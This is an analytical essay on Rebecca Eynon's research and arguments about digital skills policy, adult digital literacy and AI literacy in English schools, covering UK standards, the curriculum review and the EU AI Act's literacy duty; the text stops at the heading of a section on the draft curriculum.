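# Rebecca Eynon on digital skills policy, AI literacy and who should govern AI in education

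## Digital skills policy and the promise of social mobility

Rebecca Eynon is Professor of Education, the Internet and Society at the University of Oxford, with a joint post in the Department of Education and the Oxford Internet Institute. The Institute describes Eynon's field as learning and the internet, and the links between digital and social exclusion. Eynon argues that governments, with much help from technology companies, have written digital skills policy mainly for the economy, when they should start from what education is for. *Digital literacy on the curriculum is an opportunity* (Eynon, 2025) argues that lessons in questioning generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) "should not be the panacea for biased, unregulated, and problematic AI", and that society must also regulate the technology. Eynon is critical of commercial influence on education, though the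 University of Oxford's *Rebecca Eynon* page lists Google among the funders of Eynon's research, alongside public bodies such as the Economic and Social Research Council.

### Skills, literacy and AI literacy

Digital skills are the ability to carry out tasks with digital technology. Someone applying for a warehouse job online, for example, needs to open the employer's site, fill in the form, attach a CV in a format the site accepts and check email for a reply. A trainer can list these tasks, test them one at a time and record a pass. In *Becoming digitally literate* (2020), Eynon gives the European Commission's DigComp framework as an example of this approach. The framework has five areas of competence, such as communication and problem-solving, and eight levels of proficiency.

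Digital literacy is the wider ability to use, understand, question and help change digital technology in one's own life and in society. A digitally literate job applicant can also judge whether the advert is genuine and what the recruitment site will do with their date of birth and phone number. They might ask why the employer no longer accepts paper applications and join others in pressing for a change, which a trainer would find hard to test.

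AI literacy covers the knowledge and abilities that its advocates say people need to use and judge AI systems. A job applicant who asks a chatbot to draft a covering letter, for example, must notice if the draft includes a qualification they don't have. It would also help them to know that the employer may be using another AI system to rank applications. People disagree about how much else the term should cover. A narrow version covers only careful use, whereas Eynon wants pupils also to learn about the economics and politics of AI, and to see refusing or redesigning a system as options. The boundaries between AI literacy and related terms are also loose. The *Curriculum Review interim report joint response* (2025), written for a review of England's school curriculum, describes digital, AI, data and science literacies as overlapping with one another and with media literacy.

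### What learning is for

Eynon's complaint about how policy is framed draws on the education theorist Gert Biesta. In *What's the Point of Lifelong Learning if Lifelong Learning Has No Point?*, Biesta (2006) took from Aspin and Chapman the idea that lifelong learning serves three purposes. The economic purpose is to gain knowledge and skills for work, which helps both the worker's income and the economy. The personal purpose is to develop one's talents and make sense of one's experience. The democratic purpose is to learn to live with others on fairer and more inclusive terms. A single course can serve all three. Someone who learns to use a spreadsheet may get a bookkeeping job, manage a family budget, or check a landlord's service charges on behalf of the other tenants.

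A policy is instrumental when its makers value learning only as a means to another end, usually employment or efficiency. One way to spot such a policy is to ask whether its makers would support a course that students valued highly but that made no difference to their job prospects. Biesta recalls that critics of adult education liked to cite flower arranging and basket weaving as subjects that the public should not fund.

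Biesta draws on international policy documents to argue that policy has drifted towards instrumental aims. In 1972 a UNESCO commission under Edgar Faure treated democracy as the main reason for lifelong education and economic questions as secondary. By 1997 the OECD was stressing the need to adapt to a changing global economy. In a 2001 speech on lifelong learning by the European Commission's director-general for education and culture, Biesta counted about 6 lines out of 300 on social inclusion. Biesta concedes that the later documents mention all three purposes but rank them differently. Along with this change, Biesta also argues, learning went from a right that the state had a duty to provide for to something the state demands of citizens, with other people deciding what they learn.

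Speeches and reports are weak evidence of what happened in classrooms, and "instrumental" can sound more critical than it should. An unemployed person may want a job more than anything else a course could offer, and even Faure's commission accepted that people's motivation to learn depends largely on the search for employment. The objection therefore has to be to policies that mention education's other purposes but do little to pursue them, rather than to economic aims as such.

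### The promise and its premises

Eynon describes a disputed assumption that people with the necessary digital skills can save money, learn, find work and even achieve social mobility, whatever their social and economic background. The British government's 2017 UK Digital Strategy reflects this assumption. Eynon quotes a related paper from the same department, which called digital inclusion and skills "a gateway for citizens to achieve a broad range of positive outcomes", among them jobs, savings and better health. President Obama's Computer Science for All initiative similarly presented computer science as a new basic skill, and Singapore set out to make coding a national capability.

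The idea now extends to AI. According to Eynon and Young's *Methodology, Legend, and Rhetoric*, many policymakers regard lifelong learning as essential preparation for an "AI future". In *Understanding the potential of AI for lifelong learning*, Eynon, Davies and Salveson (2018) had already called the debate about AI and learning "relatively instrumental and narrow", because it dealt with personalised teaching and a future-proof workforce, with little discussion of other reasons people might learn.

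There is a good case for the policy, because people without basic digital skills are at a disadvantage when looking for work. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology research, cited an analysis of 9.4 million British job advertisements in which employers asked for these skills in 77% of openings.

But that figure suggests only that people who lack digital skills will find many jobs closed to them. The social mobility policymakers promise also requires that employers reward the same skills equally in people of different backgrounds, and that there are enough better jobs for the people who train. If three-quarters of employers ask for a skill, having it does little to set an applicant apart. Eynon had examined these questions in two studies published in 2018, one using survey data on adults and the other with teenagers.

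### Internet use and social class, 1997 to 2013

In *Moving on up in the Information Society?* (2018), Eynon, Deetjen and Malmberg asked whether people who used the internet were more likely to rise in social class later. They used the British Household Panel Survey and its successor, which follow the same people from year to year, and chose four rounds about five years apart, from 1997/98 to 2012/13. After excluding full-time students and retired people, they had 2,155 people who had replied in all four rounds. They measured class by occupation and employment conditions, on a four-step scale: never worked or long-term unemployed, routine and manual, intermediate, and higher managerial and professional.

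Among people in routine and manual work in 1997/98, 60% of those already online had moved up by 2012/13, compared with 17% of those who never went online. Early users may have been younger, healthier or better educated, so the researchers built a statistical model to account for these differences. It predicted each person's class in one round from their class and internet use in the round before, holding age, gender, education and health constant. A parallel set of equations predicted internet use from earlier class. Because the model included earlier class, any remaining link between internet use and later class could not simply reflect the class people had started in.

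Internet use in 1997/98 did not predict class in 2002/03, which the researchers attributed to how few Britons were online. Internet use in 2002/03 did predict class in 2007/08, with a standardised coefficient of .13, and the coefficient for the following interval was .10. A difference of one standard deviation in internet use was therefore associated with a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation in class five years later. Class also predicted later internet use, with coefficients of .13 and .21.

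A person's previous class predicted their next one with coefficients of .61 and .80 over the same two intervals, roughly five and eight times those for internet use. Poor health was also more strongly associated with class than internet use was. A long-term health condition was associated with a lower class, by .19 in 2007/08 and .12 in 2012/13.

In the article's abstract, Eynon and colleagues write that internet use has "a positive effect" on class mobility. They are more careful in the discussion section, where they write that the results do not imply causality. The model cannot rule out the possibility that people who go online early simply like to try new things, a disposition that could help them at work with or without the internet.

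What the researchers measured also differs from what policymakers promise. The first three rounds of the survey recorded only whether a person used the internet, not their digital skills, so a programmer and someone who looked up football results counted the same. The study measured absolute mobility, which is how many people changed class, rather than relative mobility, which compares the chances of people who start from different classes. When an economy adds professional jobs, many people can move up while the gap in chances between a cleaner's child and a lawyer's child stays the same. The researchers thought it too early to test relative mobility because people's class tends to settle only in their mid to late thirties. They pointed to studies from Finland in which investment in an information society had not produced a more equal one.

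Eynon and colleagues saw their findings as support for giving everyone access to the internet and the skills to use it, because non-users did appear to lose out. But the data do not support the idea that getting online frees people from the class they start in.

### Teenagers and the "pipeline to prosperity"

A coefficient for internet use also does not measure what people want from technology. Davies and Eynon (2018) studied this in *Is digital upskilling the next generation our ‘pipeline to prosperity’?*, among pupils at two schools in South Wales, one in a former mining town and the other in a deprived part of Cardiff. The title refers to ministers' description of young people as a pipeline of skilled labour for the technology industry. The researchers gave questionnaires to 113 pupils, ran workshops on games and digital habits, and interviewed 50 pupils for about half an hour each. Only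 15% of the pupils reported that their parents or guardians had been to university.

Davies and Eynon sorted the pupils into five groups by their attitude to digital technology. The largest group, the "leisurists", used it for music, videos, games and friends, and mostly saw no connection between it and a career. The "pragmatists" preferred to be outdoors and went online for particular purposes, though several had limited access at home, which may have shaped this preference. The "academic conservatives" put schoolwork first and hoped for established professions such as veterinary practice. Unusually for these schools, almost all of their parents were graduates.

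The other two groups came closest to the workers ministers had in mind, but they still fitted the plan badly. The "pc gamers", all boys, built their own computers using skills they had picked up from friends and YouTube. One of them, Paul, had tried programming in a school workshop and found it stressful because one small mistake stopped everything from working. Another, Alex, had taught himself several programming languages and was writing a game, mainly for its own sake. The "non-conformists" were mostly girls who had found companionship and ideas online that they missed at school. One of them, Gemma, was already earning money in the digital economy, drawing anime pictures on commission for a company in Japan and cashing the cheques without her parents' knowledge, but she thought she would probably never go to university.

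Gemma's case shows a weakness in the promise of social mobility through coding. Citing a government review of computer science degrees and research on women in computing, Davies and Eynon note that programmers competing for well-paid jobs also benefit from a degree from a selective university, an internship, the freedom to move for work, and being male. Most of these pupils could expect few of these advantages, and a coding lesson would not provide them.

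Davies and Eynon admit that the groups overlap, and that by stressing young people's choices they risk "an all too convenient challenge" to the official story. They did not follow the pupils into work, so the article doesn't show whether Alex's programming or Gemma's drawing helped their careers. The location also matters, because England had made computing compulsory from the age of 5 to 14, while Wales was preparing a different scheme that spread digital competence across subjects. Paul's verdict on coding came from a single workshop, so we can learn little from it about years of lessons.

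The interviews do show that teenagers in the same classrooms wanted very different things from technology, and that their families and prospects had a lot to do with this. Testing the promise of mobility directly would require following people of different backgrounds through digital skills training and into the labour market, and comparing them with people who had no training. Neither of the 2018 studies does this.

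### From the 2017 strategy to the 2026 inquiry

- **2017:** The British government publishes the UK Digital Strategy, with commitments on digital skills from basic to specialist level.
- **October 2020:** Eynon publishes *Becoming digitally literate*, which compares policy for adults in England with the experience of 30 adults on low incomes.
- **November 2025:** England's Curriculum and Assessment Review recommends more digital literacy teaching throughout school. The Royal Society (2025), in its response, asks for a system that "drives skills and growth" and prepares pupils for "fulfilling lives and well-paid jobs". Eynon welcomes the review, with reservations about AI.
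- **2026:** Members of Parliament hold an inquiry, the Education Committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education*, into AI and educational technology from nurseries to universities. Eynon gives oral evidence on 8 September.

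## An educational framing of adult digital skills

If digital skills don't reliably move people into a higher social class, policymakers need better reasons for teaching them and a better way to decide what to teach. In *Becoming digitally literate*, Eynon proposes an educational framing for adults in England, based on the purposes of education and how adults learn. She supports it by arguing that English policy defined digital skills narrowly, and that adults on low incomes learn in ways the policy overlooked and want more than it offered.

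### What English policy counted as a digital skill

Eynon begins with the UK Digital Strategy of 2017. In its chapter *Digital skills and inclusion*, ministers wrote that everyone needed digital skills if Britain was to be "a world-leading digital economy that works for everyone". They promised free basic training to adults who lacked these skills, as the state already provided for literacy and numeracy. In Eynon's reading, the strategy puts economic aims first and gives only token attention to participation in society.

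The chapter is a little more varied than that. Two of the four barriers it says keep people offline, confidence and motivation, concern how a learner feels. Ministers also planned more makerspaces in public libraries, where people can use equipment such as 3D printers. But the hope of getting people "creating technology and not just consuming it" appears in a passage about 11- and 12-year-olds, who were to receive a small programmable computer.

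To offer free training in basic digital skills, the government defined them in *National standards for essential digital skills* (2019). Exam boards used the standards to design qualifications for teaching from August 2020. The standards have an entry level for adults with little or no experience and a Level 1 for those with some. They list 19 skills in five areas: using devices and handling information, creating and editing, communicating, transacting, and being safe and responsible online.

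Eynon objects to how little some of these headings cover. "Creating" content mostly means entering and formatting text and numbers, which is useful to employers and to companies whose customers fill in forms, but much less useful to someone who wants to make and share something of their own. Being responsible online means knowing how to report worrying content and watching one's own language. At entry level, digital wellbeing means avoiding aches from poor posture at a screen. Eynon concludes that policies like these treat people as "obedient users of commercial products".

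The *National standards for essential digital skills* contain more than these examples suggest. Entry-level learners also record sound and video. At Level 1, people learn that the top search results may be paid for and that a source may have reasons to mislead them. They also learn about their legal rights to see, correct or delete the data that organisations hold about them. The standards leave some room for critical judgement, but mainly so that learners can protect themselves as individual customers. They do not cover joining with other people to change a service.

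The government judged its progress by national surveys, which mostly asked whether people could operate a device or complete tasks such as looking for a job online. Eynon argues that these questions reinforced the narrow definition. The headline figures also overstate people's skills, as FutureDotNow, a charity that works with employers, pointed out in *DSIT’s review of the Essential Digital Skills for Work* (2026). By the usual measure, which requires people to be able to do at least one task in each skill area, 92% of UK adults have the essential digital skills for life, but only 53% can do all 26 tasks.

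Eynon accepts that policy documents don't determine what happens in a classroom. Tutors adapt to what their students already know, and many work around government targets. The policy analysis therefore shows what officials asked for, which may be narrower than what tutors taught.

### How thirty adults learned to use the internet

For the second claim, Eynon drew on telephone interviews with 30 adults, in two rounds over a year. People in the first round had answered the Oxford Internet Survey, a national survey of internet use in Britain, and a recruitment agency found the people for the second. All lived in the most deprived fifth of areas in England and had household incomes below £20,000, when the median was £26,500. Some had jobs, while others were retired, unemployed, ill or caring for relatives. Most digital skills schemes would have included them in their target group, yet all used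 the internet confidently and for many purposes.

The interviews took about 45 minutes each and followed a life-history approach. People described how they had first gone online, how they had learned since then and what they would like to learn next. Eynon then looked for themes across the transcripts.

Most people had started using the internet when they had both an opportunity and a goal of their own, usually with some encouragement or pressure from outside. Jessica got a computer to help with her daughter's schooling, and later used it to pay for school lunches and read the local newspaper. Michael started as a teenager on a dial-up connection at his sister's home. He looked up football results for his own enjoyment and for his grandmother, who bet on them in the pools. Eynon contrasts these beginnings with those of adults whom a job centre sends on a course. Their main experience of the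 internet may be a benefits claim that they have to get right because their income depends on it.

Eynon explains how people kept learning by using education researcher Brigid Barron's idea of a learning ecology, the combination of people, places, devices and activities through which a person learns. Lisa worked most things out alone and asked her daughter about the rest. Karen used the internet more after she got a tablet, because she could carry it around the house instead of fetching a laptop and plugging it in. A few people had taken courses, at work, in a library or at the suggestion of a job centre, but most had learned by trial and error, from online videos and from friends and family.

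A learning ecology also limits what a person finds out. Debbie said that her phone "can do a million things that I don't know". Martin, who cared for his housebound wife, had looked for free online courses but had never heard of MOOCs, the open courses that many universities put online. Technology can also limit what people learn. Anne found selling on eBay "dead simple" because the app took her through it step by step, but Eynon argues that such apps also leave people with less understanding of the internet and fewer ways to change it.

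Interviewees also expressed a good deal of discontent. The interviewers asked everyone to describe the internet as a person. Michael pictured a clever businessman. Jessica pictured a small man giving orders, but thought that "we can find out ways to change". Fiona worried that people in poverty could now take out payday loans online without facing anyone in a shop. Mathew said that automation had cut the workforce at a nearby factory from about 5,000 to 500. Some people feared losing their benefits if they didn't show that they were looking for work online.

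Eynon takes these worries as a sign that people want a wider education that also covers the responsibilities of companies and governments. That fits Jessica's answer quite well, but Michael wanted somebody to police the internet, and Fiona wanted protection for people at risk of debt. A government could do both without teaching anyone anything. Eynon also doesn't report how many interviewees held each view. She does cite survey evidence that such unease is common, including a finding that 70% of British internet users are not comfortable with advertisers tracking them, but this doesn't show that they want lessons on tracking.

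### Two changes to adult education

Eynon wants companies to have less influence over digital skills policy, and she also makes two recommendations about education. One is to plan teaching around changes in people's lives and what they already know. Parents may want to learn when their children start school, and other adults when they retire or illness keeps them at home. Tutors would also need to find out about each person's learning ecology. For example, someone who always asks her daughter for help may want to practise fixing the problems that come up when her daughter is out, and someone who owns only a phone should learn on a phone.

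Eynon also recommends including social change even in courses for beginners. She notes that policymakers tend to reserve the more creative and transformative uses of technology for advanced specialists. Yet the interviewees cared about what the internet was doing to society, though few wanted to become coders. Eynon calls a focus on operating skills a missed opportunity at best and a form of exclusion at worst, and suggests that courses take a community-focused approach.

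The article doesn't include a lesson plan, but one might start with a class practising on the local council's online forms. If the students found that a form timed out before a slow typist could finish, they could email the council together to ask for more time. They would still practise filling in forms and sending email, and the council might fix the problem.

These two recommendations can conflict. If tutors start from what adults want, many will ask to learn how to video call their grandchildren and may resent a discussion of surveillance. Eynon could answer that people can't ask for things they have never heard of, as Martin's case shows. But a tutor could use the same argument to add almost anything to a course. Critical questions seem easiest to justify when they come from a problem a student has brought to class, like the form that times out.

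### What confident users can't tell us

The study's biggest weakness is that Eynon chose people who had already succeeded. This was a sensible way to show that people on low incomes can become competent and to learn how they did it, but it can't show what set them apart from neighbours who never learned. Lisa had a helpful daughter, but many people with equally helpful daughters may still be unable to use the internet. To find out whether a learning ecology makes the difference, a researcher would need to interview both groups.

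Support from other people may even remove the need to learn. *Three-quarters of adults facing digital barriers are of working age*, published in October 2026 by the digital inclusion charity Good Things Foundation, reported that over 2.2 million UK adults depend on others to go online for them. Some of them might do better with a simple course that teaches one task at a time, which is close to what Eynon criticises.

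Most of the adults interviewed managed without classes, so one could also ask why the state should pay for them. Eynon answers that people who teach themselves learn only what they and the people around them can discover. This is a good answer, but it doesn't always justify a course. A librarian could have told Martin about MOOCs in five minutes. The case for teaching is stronger when a whole family or neighbourhood lacks knowledge that takes time to learn, such as how to make a company correct its records.

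Rewriting the content of the official qualifications would directly affect very few adults, because few take them. According to Good Things Foundation's *Basic Digital Skills* (2024), 17,510 people in England started one in 2022/23, compared with 222,990 course starts in literacy. The charity suggests that a qualification may not be the kind of support people value. That would fit Eynon's argument, but funding could also explain the low numbers, because the adult education budget had fallen by £1 billion since 2010.

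A jobseeker who has to submit a form today needs someone to help fill it in, and a discussion of how the job centre monitors claimants can wait. The narrow approach is plainly better here, but this supports a help desk more than a narrow course, since several weeks of lessons on formatting wouldn't meet the deadline either.

There is some evidence that digital training helps jobseekers over a longer period. FutureDotNow's *How to be work-ready in the age of AI* describes a 2026 project in South-West England with people on the Restart Scheme, a government employment programme. The charity reports that adding essential digital and AI skills to such programmes almost doubled people's chances of getting a job. FutureDotNow ran the project with the training agency Cosmic and the consultancy Accenture, and calls it a rapid proof of concept, so it would be good to see independent researchers repeat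 it. The participants also had one-to-one coaching and supported practice, which are closer to what Eynon recommends than to a list of tasks. The project did not test whether a narrow course works better than a broad one.

### The standards and local projects in 2026

The Department for Education revised the standards in July 2026. The new *Essential digital skills standards* (2026) have five levels instead of two and cover AI at every level. Some of Eynon's criticism no longer applies. Learners now compare sources, including text written by AI, before they reach Level 1. At Level 2, they compare the privacy settings of different platforms, learn that algorithms affect who sees their posts, and check whether an AI system's suggestions are biased.

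Other parts of the criticism still fit well. Creating content still mostly means producing well-formatted documents, now with help from AI. The skills under "ethical use of technology" concern the learner's own conduct, such as being kind, respecting copyright and being honest about using AI. The glossary defines "algorithmic bias", but the term does not appear among the skills. The glossary's definition of digital literacy is quite broad and includes understanding risks and making informed choices, but it does not include taking part in changing the technology.

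The clearest example is a new strand on digital agreements. At the lowest level, adults learn how to find the box for accepting a shop's terms and conditions, and learn that they can buy things without reading the terms. Two levels up, they accept agreements "independently". At Level 1 they use an AI tool to summarise the terms, and at Level 2 they judge how good the summary is. This is practical advice, since hardly anyone reads these documents in full. Level 1 learners also find out where they can decline or change a setting. But learners don't discuss at any level why companies write contracts that their customers can't follow, or who could make them stop.

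Teaching may also be slow to change. The Department for Education (2026) put the new standards into effect at once but kept the existing qualifications and funding rules. It lists training providers, exam boards, employers, regional authorities and digital inclusion organisations among those it consulted, but not learners. In 2020 Eynon hoped that the department's growing role in adult digital skills would be an opportunity for an educational framing. The department wrote both the 2019 and the 2026 standards, so putting education officials in charge has not been enough to produce that framing.

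Eynon's advice to build on people's lives and existing learning has fared better. A progress report on the government's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* (2026) describes an £11.9 million fund that supported 85 local projects in England and work elsewhere in the UK. Officials wrote that digital inclusion works best when trusted local people provide the help and "when we meet people where they are". In 13 communities, for example, Age UK volunteers helped older people who were anxious about the internet practise everyday tasks, and almost all of the learners used their new skills between sessions. The government also promised to keep telephone and face-to-face services for people who need them, which helps those who never learn digital skills.

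The government chose these success stories itself, so they are weak evidence that the approach works in general. In November, the science and technology department (DSIT) published an evaluation, *Digital Inclusion Innovation Fund* (2026), that covers how the projects ran, their impact and their economics.

The reasons ministers give for this have changed less than the methods. The action plan's list of aims puts economic growth and "more money in people's pockets" first, ahead of better public services and a better life for everyone. In October 2026 the government followed it with DCMS's *Digital and Technologies Jobs Plan* (2026), which aims to open more routes into technology jobs, especially for young people, and to build a skilled workforce.

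## AI literacy in schools and the limits of teaching people to cope

Adults can usually turn down a digital skills course, but pupils have to study whatever is on the curriculum. In November 2025 Eynon extended the argument to schools in a comment on England's Curriculum and Assessment Review, in which an independent panel led by Becky Francis examined what young people learn up to the age of 19. She supported most of what the panel said about digital literacy but worried that schools would end up teaching pupils to put up with AI as companies now supply it.

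### What the review recommended

Computing was in a poor state when the panel looked at it. Schools that follow the national curriculum must teach it to every pupil up to 16, yet the official programme for 14- to 16-year-olds is three bullet points long. In a poll for the review, about 80% of teachers from maintained schools said that the only pupils this age who had computing lessons were those taking Computer Science as a GCSE, the exams pupils in England take at 16. That GCSE is taken by 20% of boys and 6% of girls. Computing's share of teaching time for this age group fell from 5% in 2011/12 to 2% in 2024/25, or half an hour in a 25-hour week.

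The panel recommended that the government specify what pupils should learn in computing, including about AI, at each stage, and replace the Computer Science GCSE with a broader one in Computing. Officials would also check which other subjects now depend on digital methods, as geography does on mapping software. English and citizenship lessons would do more to help pupils judge what they read and watch, and citizenship would become compulsory in primary schools.

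The panel preferred the term "digital literacy" to "digital skills" because skills can quickly become outdated without the knowledge behind them. Its definition is wider than the task lists that Eynon had criticised in adult education because it includes critical judgement about the risks and effects of technology, but it does not include changing the technology. Eynon praised the early start in primary school, the broader GCSE and the attention to digital and media literacy beyond AI.

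### What researchers saw in classrooms

Eynon's own evidence that the panel was right about the problem came from the EdTech Equity Project, or Towards Equity-Focused EdTech, an Oxford study of technology and fairness in secondary schools across England. The project uses ethnography, in which researchers spend time in a place, observe people and talk to them about what they do. According to Eynon, the researchers found that pupils often had trouble with word processing, handling files and sending emails. Many schools were unclear about who should teach digital literacy, or in which subject. Equipment varied widely between schools, and in all of them teachers and pupils were confused or worried about when it was appropriate to use AI.

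Watching pupils at work helps to find such gaps, because a teenager who reports being confident with computers in a survey may still be unable to find yesterday's homework. But observation is a poor way to measure how common the gaps are. Eynon's comment doesn't give the number of schools or the share of pupils who struggled, so "often" and "many" can't be treated as national figures.

Couceiro (2025), in *(Digital) literacy and EdTech*, reports on a meeting between the Oxford project and a Scottish literacy network. Many people there said that school librarians now taught research skills less because pupils had their own tablets and laptops and everyone assumed they could look things up.

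Some of the difficulty starts with ordinary reading and writing. In *Turning back the page on digital literacy*, Couceiro, Eynon and Hakimi (2026) analyse three classroom scenes from two secondary schools, in which pupils used an "adaptive" platform meant to improve their literacy. Adaptive platforms keep assessing pupils and use the results to choose what comes next. The researchers apply Louise Rosenblatt's theory that meaning arises in a transaction between a reader and a text, treating the platform as the text and the pupil as its reader. They identify "transactional breakdowns", moments when no meaningful exchange could take place. As a hypothetical example, a pupil who can't follow the written instructions might click at random, and the software would then choose the next exercise as if the clicks showed what the pupil understood.

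If this happens often, the pupils who most need help with reading will get the least from software bought to help them. Three scenes can show how a breakdown happens, but not how often it happens or whether the platform helped other pupils. Difficulty with reading probably affects AI literacy too, since a pupil who reads slowly will find it hard to compare a chatbot's long answer with a textbook.

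### A proactive response to AI

Eynon agrees with the panel that schools should prepare pupils for a fast-changing world, but not for "some kind of inevitable AI future". She argues that people made AI and that it reflects their economic, political and cultural choices. People can still choose differently, and pupils will be among those choosing. Teaching pupils only to adapt treats these choices as already made, which Eynon calls a reactive response. In a proactive response, people would decide what kind of education and society they want and try to shape AI accordingly.

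AI will probably be common when today's pupils start work, and a school that ignored this would let them down. But AI need not keep its present form, and Eynon's argument depends only on this point. For example, a company decides whether its homework chatbot stores pupils' conversations, and a law or a large customer could reverse that decision.

The panel had not claimed that the future was fixed. It wrote that young people need the knowledge and skills "to shape our changing social and physical environment". Eynon's warning concerned how others might interpret the recommendations, and the UK government's *Government Response Curriculum and Assessment Review* (2025) gave some grounds for it. Ministers accepted all the recommendations on school subjects and promised lessons on AI literacy and on bias in technology. They also wrote of "an increasingly technology- and AI-enabled future" and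 of a "pipeline of digital talent", much the same metaphor that Davies and Eynon had questioned in South Wales. They planned to explore a new qualification in data science and AI at A-level standard, partly to keep Britain a world leader in the field. The panel had not proposed it, as the Raspberry Pi Foundation pointed out in *A new qualification in data science and AI for students in England?*

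Eynon wants a proactive response that promotes criticality, inclusion and responsibility. Criticality means that pupils learn about the economics, politics and culture of a technology as well as how to use it. When they study misinformation, they would learn to spot it and ask why it occurs and how it affects society. After working out that a photograph is fake, for example, a class could ask who earned money when people shared it. Eynon also suggests lessons on AI's environmental costs, on how its economics favour powerful companies in certain parts of the world, and on surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour.

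Pupils would learn about inclusion mainly by designing things. They might make digital work about life in their own community, use code to explore discrimination in AI, or design something their school or neighbourhood needs. A class could test whether speech-recognition software works equally well for all its pupils' accents. Eynon wants this work at every age rather than only in the new GCSE, and hopes it will give pupils a stronger sense of social responsibility and of what technology can't fix. The comment includes no results from classes that have tried it.

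Responsibility, in Eynon's sense, is less a topic for lessons than a limit on what anyone should expect lessons to achieve.

### Who should deal with AI's mistakes

Social scientists use the word responsibilisation for making individuals responsible for a problem that companies or governments caused or could fix. Eynon's version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Generative AI makes mistakes and is often biased.
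2. Policy on AI literacy asks users to learn to notice these faults and deal with them.
3. Users then do work that the developers should have done, so responsibility moves from companies to individuals.
4. Society therefore needs to regulate and change AI as well as teach people about it.

Generative AI does make mistakes. As it improves, they become rarer but harder to catch, because a pupil who has checked ten correct answers is unlikely to check the eleventh. The account of literacy policy is also fair. The panel wanted pupils to understand AI's limitations and use it "without becoming dependent on it".

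The claim that AI lessons shift responsibility to users is much weaker. Teaching children to cross the road doesn't excuse a speeding driver. Lessons shift responsibility only if they replace rules, or if people start to blame users for failing to spot mistakes. Good evidence would be a minister citing AI lessons as a reason to drop a regulation, or a company defending a faulty product by pointing to its users' training. Eynon's comment gives no example of either, and in one passage she calls the shift only a "risk".

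Pupils need knowledge to check a chatbot's answers, and the Curriculum and Assessment Review panel itself called secure knowledge "essential to discerning truth from falsehoods". But pupils tend to ask chatbots about things they haven't learned yet, which they are least able to check. Weak readers find checking even harder. Even excellent AI literacy lessons will therefore leave many pupils unprotected, whether or not anyone has shifted responsibility onto them.

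To see what each remedy can do, suppose a 13-year-old asks a chatbot when women in Britain won the vote on the same terms as men, and it answers 1918. The correct answer is 1928, because under the 1918 law only some women over 30 could vote.

A skills lesson would teach the pupil to check the date in a textbook or on a reliable website. A pupil who remembers to check can correct the homework, but the chatbot may still give the next pupil the same wrong date.

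In a critical lesson, students would ask why the answer sounded so certain. They would learn that the chatbot produces likely text from patterns in its training data, in which "1918" and "votes for women" often appear together. They might also ask why the company released a product that makes such mistakes, and whether their school should use it for history homework. This lesson would not correct the chatbot either, but it could change what the school does.

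A rule for the company could help pupils who never suspected a mistake. Parliament might, for example, require anyone selling a chatbot to schools to test it on curriculum questions, publish the error rate and correct reported mistakes within a set time. No rule could make every answer true, so pupils would still need to know how to check, but they would have fewer mistakes to find. Eynon's comment doesn't propose a particular rule. A badly designed rule might lead companies to block useful questions.

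### Half an hour a week

Teachers whose pupils can't yet attach a file to an email may wonder when they will have time to teach surveillance capitalism. Part of the answer is to use other subjects besides computing. In citizenship, pupils can discuss who profits from misinformation without using a computer. Teachers can also combine critical questions with basic skills. If a class writes to the makers of its reading platform to ask what data they keep, pupils also practise word processing, attachments and email.

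Staffing is a harder problem. According to the Curriculum and Assessment Review, only 66% of those teaching computer science to 11- to 14-year-olds in 2024/25 had a relevant qualification beyond A level, and even a computing degree may not cover the economics of the AI industry. Where time or expertise runs out, the basics should come first, because pupils need them in every other subject. But that is a better reason to shorten the critical lesson than to drop it.

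"Literacy" may also be the wrong word for some of what Eynon wants. In *After digital literacy*, Nichols, LeBlanc and Garcia argue that the term ties lessons to what people can analyse as text, which makes it hard to address the technical and economic sides of digital technology. A pupil could study a chatbot's answer and learn nothing about the data centre or the contract behind it. The article by Couceiro and colleagues has a similar problem, because treating the platform as a text helps to explain what goes wrong when a pupil uses it, but not why the school bought it. Eynon's list of topics includes the economics, but pupils may still end up studying texts if a school leaves AI literacy to its English department.

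### Can pupils change AI?

Eynon suggests that people can change AI through how they use it, by refusing it or by redesigning it. One class will not persuade an AI company to retrain its model, and pupils can't easily refuse a platform their teacher uses to set homework. They have a better chance of influencing which products their school uses, and they will soon be voters, at 16 if the UK government's planned change takes effect. The realistic hope is that pupils will learn to take part in decisions by schools and parliaments, but this gives them some power over AI only if those bodies are willing to make rules about it.

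Companies also promise to help students shape AI. *Critiquing AI in Education* (2025), an editorial from Oxford's Department of Education for the journal *Postdigital Science and Education*, gives the example of NextGenAI, a $50 million partnership between OpenAI and leading universities. One of its stated aims is to "prepare the next generation to shape AI's future". The editorial objects that such schemes commit education to AI before much discussion of whether education needs or wants it. One way to distinguish this kind of promise from Eynon's is to ask whether pupils may conclude that their school should not use a product at all. Eynon's allows that conclusion, because her list includes refusal.

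*Critiquing AI in Education* also warns critics of AI that attending only to the technology "seems to let education off the hook". On this view, generative AI spread easily because people already thought of education as something convenient that companies could automate and sell directly to students. If a chatbot can do the homework, for instance, somebody should ask why the school set it. The editorial adds that critics who blame only technology can end up allied with campaigners who want screen-free classrooms and more traditional schooling.

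Eynon avoids some of this, because she asks what kind of education people want and her project studies schools as well as software. But when she discusses responsibility, she mentions only developers and individuals. In the voting example, the school chose the chatbot, set the homework and decided whether anyone would check the answers, so it should take some of the blame if a whole class learns the wrong date.

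### A literacy duty on organisations

European Union law complicates the contrast between teaching users and regulating companies, because it makes AI literacy a legal duty of organisations. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains that Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025 to providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. The article originally required both to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating the systems for them, so the employer, rather than the worker, would have broken the law if nobody had any training.

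This duty is a counterexample to any general claim that literacy policy relieves companies of responsibility, but it covers only some of the people who use AI. A French school that uses an AI marking system would have to consider what its teachers know, but probably not what its pupils know, since pupils don't operate the system on the school's behalf. The duty also does not make the marking more accurate, which is a matter for other rules.

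On 27 July 2026 the EU changed the wording, so that organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. Interface sees this as a flexible approach that puts organisations' own measures at the centre. It also looks like a weaker duty. An inspector could previously ask whether the employer had, as far as it could, made sure that staff knew enough, but may now be able to ask only what the employer did to help. For staff with only general exposure to AI, Interface suggests that a record of awareness training would be suitable documentation. This could turn a law meant to bind organisations into a means of responsibilisation, because an employer could produce that record after an accident and blame the worker who had taken the course.

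Britain has no equivalent duty. Its government instead aims to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030, in partnership with Google, Microsoft, IBM and others.

### The draft curriculum

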